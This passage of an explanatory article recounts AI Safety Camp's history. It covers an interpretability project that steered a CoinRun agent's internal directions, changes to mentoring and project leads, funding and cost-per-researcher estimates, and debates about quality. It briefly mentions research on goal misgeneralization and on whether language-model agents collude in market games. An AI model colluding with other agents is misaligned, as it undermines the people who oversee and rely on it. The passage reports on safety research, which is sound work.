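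Single neurons were less informative, because the team found that individual neurons in the agent's hidden state, the part of its network that carries information from one step to the next, responded to several features depending on the context. Neuroscientists have found the same "mixed selectivity" in brains performing tasks. The team therefore turned to directions, which are combinations of neurons that vary together. A later study of a maze-solving agent, *how does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, likewise found that the agent's network had no channels (groups of units) specific to particular targets and tended to reuse the same channels for different targets.

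The main practical obstacle was the quality of the simulated images. A search for whatever activates a neuron most may settle on a flaw in the simulator, and the resulting sequence would then show nothing about how the agent plays the real game.

Some of the later work appears in *Saliency as causality*, an unfinished draft article available online. It names no authors, but it almost certainly comes from this project because it describes the same method and the same kind of agent. The researchers checked their simulator by replacing the trained agent with an untrained one and then with a rule that always jumped right. The simulated game remained roughly realistic in both cases. They had made the task easier by turning off CoinRun's background images, but play still sometimes continued in the simulator after the agent had reached the coin. CaveFlyer, a game with more complex dynamics, looked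 out of reach for a simulator of that size, although they never finished training one for it.

The draft's most interesting experiment tests whether the directions control the agent's behaviour. CoinRun agents can land safely on boxes but die on buzzsaws. Whenever the agent's hidden state moved in the direction that seemed to represent a buzzsaw, the researchers moved it in the direction for a box instead. The agent then jumped onto buzzsaws much more often. A similar change made it jump into chasms, as if it expected to land on an island. This is the right kind of test because it checks a prediction about what the agent will do after a specific change to its network. But the draft has only a reminder to add statistics where the death rates should be, so the size of the effect is unknown.

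The draft still lists two plans from the June summary as future work: explaining the agent layer by layer, and training it out of an unwanted behaviour inside the simulator.

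## Choosing topics, using mentors, and what later camps changed

Up to the fifth camp, few teams had an experienced adviser, who might have warned the common-pool team not to spend months building its own game. Ellen described in May 2022 how teams had formed and found mentors. At the first camp, people who already knew the field submitted proposals and formed teams around them. Later camps admitted applicants who had thought less about which problems to work on. Each team could approach people on a list of willing mentors only after settling on a topic. The organisers managed to connect at most a few teams per camp with a mentor who suited the project.

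A team that committed to a question before looking for a mentor who knew about it was unlikely to find a good match. The two teams with research mentors at the fifth camp avoided this by working on a problem from the mentor's earlier work.

### Two outside views of the mentoring

Oliver Habryka evaluated the camp for the Long-Term Future Fund in early 2021, before the fifth edition had produced results, and the fund gave it $85,000 to run a virtual and a physical camp. He had recommended two earlier grants. Before the first grant, he worried most about personal conflict, which had affected many past participants badly, judging by the reviews he had read. By the second grant, he was most concerned about mentoring. Everyone at the second camp had produced a write-up or some code, but he saw no sign that any alignment researcher had commented on the work. He considered feedback on research directions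 one of the most important things for newcomers.

For the 2021 decision, Habryka surveyed some past participants and talked to alumni who had since done promising work. As far as he could tell, the mentoring had hardly improved. But some alumni reported very large benefits, and none reported substantial harm. At worst, they thought the camp was slightly less useful than what they would have done instead. He also concluded that newcomers wanted more programmes of this kind than existed, so the camp wasn't crowding out a better one.

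Habryka gave no number of respondents, and the alumni he talked to because of their promising work were likely to think well of the camp. Other respondents came from earlier editions and may have seen it at its worst. Ellen wrote in 2025, on one of AI Safety Camp's fundraising pages, that the third and fourth editions had been the weakest. He was burned out during the third, which was spread across the rooms of a Spanish hotel, and COVID forced the fourth online at short notice. Both had very small budgets, whereas in 2021 the camp received $35,000 from another funder in addition to the $85,000. The fifth camp may therefore have been better than the ones Habryka heard about, although it still matched teams with mentors in the old way.

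Charlie Steiner, an independent alignment researcher, interviewed a sample of participants and mentors in early 2022. He had expected the camp's value to be 35% signalling (showing employers and funders what one can do), 25% research results and 15% learning. Afterwards he put it at 35% testing fit, 30% signalling and 15% research results, with the rest in smaller benefits. His interviewees said the camp was short and they had mainly wanted to produce something they could be proud of. They often valued what they had learned about themselves. They got surprisingly little from their mentors, most of whom gave occasional advice and proofread the final report.

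Steiner did not say which camps his interviewees had attended or how many people he interviewed, and he had not spoken to the organisers. He interviewed nobody from the sixth camp, so the fifth was the most recent he could have covered. Some of his interviewees may well have been on the six teams in Ellen's review, but there is no way to check.

Habryka wanted more mentoring, while Steiner's interviewees had little use for the mentoring they got. The small amount of mentoring probably explains both findings. Steiner made an exception for mentors who spent a lot of time on it, which most understandably didn't. Someone who heard from a mentor a few times in four months can't know what weekly supervision would have been like.

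Habryka and Steiner judged the camp by different standards. Habryka cared about the quality of the research and the feedback on it, while Steiner counted it as a kind of success when people decided that alignment research wasn't for them. Team members can find out whether they enjoy research even if they have no mentor and their project fails. But feedback matters for testing fit too, because someone who struggles with a badly chosen problem may wrongly conclude that they are bad at research.

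Ellen, who knew all the teams, replied that Steiner's percentages matched his own impressions of the first five camps. He added that contacts had mattered a lot for some alumni's careers, and that he couldn't separate them from signalling and testing fit. He agreed that the research done at past camps had been worth less than testing fit and making contacts, but thought that attempting rigorous research together did a lot to prepare participants to contribute to the field. He guessed that research would account for 35% of the value of future in-person camps, and testing fit for 15%.

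### From mentors' problems to project leads

The sixth camp, which began in January 2022, reversed the order. Mentors such as John Wentworth and Beth Barnes proposed open problems, and people applied to work on one of them. adamShimi addressed the call to people who did not yet feel able to choose their own research problems. Ellen gave a different reason for the change, saying the organisers wanted to serve their mentors better. Steiner guessed that some earlier teams had picked bad projects and run into trouble, which fits adamShimi's description of whom the camp was for. Neither Ellen nor adamShimi tied the change to anything that happened at the fifth camp.

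Progress was mixed when Ellen described it that May. About three mentors were slightly negative about the experience, and three others were somewhat to very positive. Half or more of the teams explored a different angle from the one their mentor had planned. Some of these teams may have lost focus, and others may have found a better angle, but giving a team a question did not determine what it worked on. About two participants seemed likely to keep working with their mentor.

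Steiner doubted that closer supervision would add to the total amount of research, since mentors could have spent the same hours on their own work. Ellen agreed that it would not within the five months of a camp, but was very unsure about the decades afterwards. If supervision costs about as much research as it produces, a camp that wants to grow has to manage with less of it. Later editions did so. (Ellen planned the seventh, in autumn 2022, as something closer to a research lab. About six fairly experienced people would each invite independent researchers to explore a neglected area in person.)

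In 2023 the organisers introduced research leads. According to AI Safety Camp's call for the eighth edition, a research lead proposes a project, guides it, works on it alongside the rest of the team and changes the plan if it fails. Each team also has a coordinator, who schedules meetings and checks members' progress on their tasks. One of the first research leads was Jacob Pfau, from the fifth camp's CoinRun team. Members had to work at least 10 hours a week, or about 150 hours over the 15 weeks, compared with 100 hours at earlier camps.

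From the ninth edition, in 2024, research leads also chose their own teams. AI Safety Camp explained in a funding request that reviewing applications to the teams had taken the organisers more time than anything else. Reviewers often couldn't tell whether an applicant suited a project that required specific skills, but the person who had designed the project usually could. The format also spared the organisers from competing with other programmes for scarce mentors.

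These reasons mostly concern workload and supply, and the change worked on both counts. The first eight editions had 251 participants in total, or about 31 each. The ninth had 159 participants, the most of any camp until then, and two staff, the fewest, according to AI Safety Camp's *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10*.

The obvious danger is that beginners will lead beginners. Linda Linsefors, who initiated the first camp and helped run the eighth, ninth and tenth, called this a serious question. In a reply to critics of AI Safety Camp, she argued that leading one well-planned project is much easier than mentoring people in general. The organisers therefore required a written plan, helped improve it where necessary and expected the lead to take an active part in the work.

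The 2026 edition kept this format, with the role now called "project lead". In its call for proposals, AI Safety Camp asked leads of research projects to have some research experience, such as a year of a PhD or an earlier safety programme, and to commit at least 10 hours a week. Everyone who applied on time got a call with an organiser and a chance to revise their proposal before the organiser judged it. AI Safety Camp told donors that Robert Kralisch, who handled the research projects, had accepted 19 of 31 proposals, and that Ellen was preparing 10 projects on stopping or pausing AI development.

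AI Safety Camp's *11th edition*, the page for applicants, listed 27 public projects scheduled to run from 12 January to 19 April 2026. They covered a far wider range than the six projects in 2021, which had all been technical. The camp's announcement included a channel for short videos, a model of how countries might reach a treaty to pause AI, and experiments on whether language-model agents collude in market games.

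The organisers then began raising money for a twelfth camp. Ellen's *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp* set a minimum of $20,000, a goal of $90,000 and a deadline of 6 March 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant-maker, had promised to match donations until the end of March. It had $90,000 left for matching at the time of that request and $50,000 by the time of a later version from AI Safety Camp, so donors had probably given about $40,000 in between. Neither version gave dates for the camp.

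### The argument over quality and cost

The camp had been short of money since 2022, when FTX collapsed, a cryptocurrency exchange whose money had paid for some of the camp's grants. The organisers froze $255,000 in case they had to return it. In June 2023 they also froze a year's salary for three staff, and ran the ninth edition as volunteers. An evaluator for two funders told them he had been too busy to assess the camp, but guessed that most of its projects didn't greatly interest him. In *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, Remmelt and Linsefors (2024; Ellen posts under his first name) asked for enough donations to reach $28,000. They eventually raised $65,500 for the tenth edition on the crowdfunding site Manifund.

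Part of their case was a preliminary estimate that the camp produced one new AI safety researcher for every $12,000 to $30,000 spent. The estimate came from Arb Research, a consultancy they had commissioned. In *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, Holton and Yagudin treated new researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field as the camp's main contribution. They surveyed alumni, but people with strong feelings about a programme are more likely to respond, so they also looked up the careers of 101 participants in the fourth, fifth and sixth camps. They identified those who did more safety research afterwards and judged whether each would have succeeded without the camp.

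Arb Research thought the most reasonable estimate was that 7.9% of participants had become researchers because of the camp, which would match 8 people out of 101. It gave a 70% chance that the true rate was between 5% and 10%. The most cautious estimate, which assumed that nobody who didn't answer the survey had become a researcher because of the camp, was 4 out of 249, or 1.6%.

They based the cost on the organisers' proposed budgets of $60,000 to $300,000 a year. At a rate of 5% to 10%, a camp with 100 participants would produce five to ten new researchers at $6,000 to $60,000 each, depending on the budget. At 1.6%, each would cost $37,500 to $187,500. The published range is narrower than the uncertainty in the two inputs.

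The estimate also mixes data from different camps. The evaluators measured careers after the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, but the cost per researcher depends on attendance, which had risen sharply under the newer format. If participants in large camps with less experienced leads are less likely to become researchers, the true cost is higher. Arb Research's directors were alumni of the camp, although the main evaluator had no connection with it. Holton later cautioned that one can't cleanly compare the cost per researcher with that of MATS, a more selective programme that pairs newcomers with established researchers, because many people attend MATS after the camp.

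MATS was central to the criticism that followed the 2024 appeal. One commenter argued that the best applicants now went to MATS, and that funders might have had good reasons to refuse the camp. All but two of the papers on the organisers' list were from 2021 or earlier, and those two appeared in a second-tier journal and at a workshop. The commenter also argued that counting new researchers can mislead, because a few people do most of the valuable research.

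An alumnus who had given €5,000 replied that the list had only eight papers. Six were from the four years starting in 2018 and two were from the next two years. That is a drop from 1.5 a year to one, which is too small to show a decline. However, one of the two later papers, the journal article, was probably the soft maximin paper from the fifth camp. If so, the later camps had only one paper on the list, and the commenter's point was a little stronger than it seemed.

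The organisers' record of grants to camp projects is evidence against the view that the camps simply declined. Projects had received about $1.4 million by early 2025. About three quarters of this went to projects from the sixth camp onwards, including $594,000 for a single policy project that began in 2023. Projects from the fifth camp received only $49,000, although that camp produced the best-known paper, on goal misgeneralization. However, grants show what funders hoped for more than what researchers achieved.

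Linsefors did not dispute that MATS had stronger participants. She wrote that the camp deliberately set a lower bar because no selection process is perfect and hundreds of people worth mentoring couldn't get into MATS or couldn't leave their jobs for it. She thought most of the benefit came from what people learned, so a list of papers was a poor measure of it. She also reported that one participant in the previous camp regretted joining and thought they would have learned more by spending the time differently.

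The argument resumed when Remmelt (2025), in *We don't want to post again*, linked to an appeal for the eleventh edition. Habryka, who had recommended the $85,000 grant four years earlier, now thought the camp had got worse, though he wasn't very confident. Linsefors replied that this was one person's opinion, and that his change of mind had coincided with a general fall in AI safety funding. The camp accepted every project that met a minimum standard, so she expected people to dislike many of them and to disagree about which ones.

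Another commenter asked whether stipends were worth their cost, and Linsefors calculated that they made up 76% of the full budget. The camp could evidently run without stipends, since the organisers had no money for them when they invited proposals for 2026. Longterm Wiki's *General support of AI Safety Camp*, a record of grants, lists $90,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025 and a pledge to match up to $110,000 more.

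Many alumni defended the camp on the fundraising page. Lucius Bushnaq wrote that without the sixth edition he might never have worked in AI safety, and that the project he started there had continued for two more years. Such comments show that the camp can change careers, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does, because people who gained nothing have little reason to comment. Chris Leong, who had attended in 2020 and later led a project, also donated but wanted stricter selection of projects, because he thought newcomers couldn't be expected to judge which ones were worth pursuing. Linsefors replied that every project already needed a plausible explanation of how it would help. AI Safety Camp nevertheless planned to examine the assumptions behind each proposal more rigorously for the twelfth edition.
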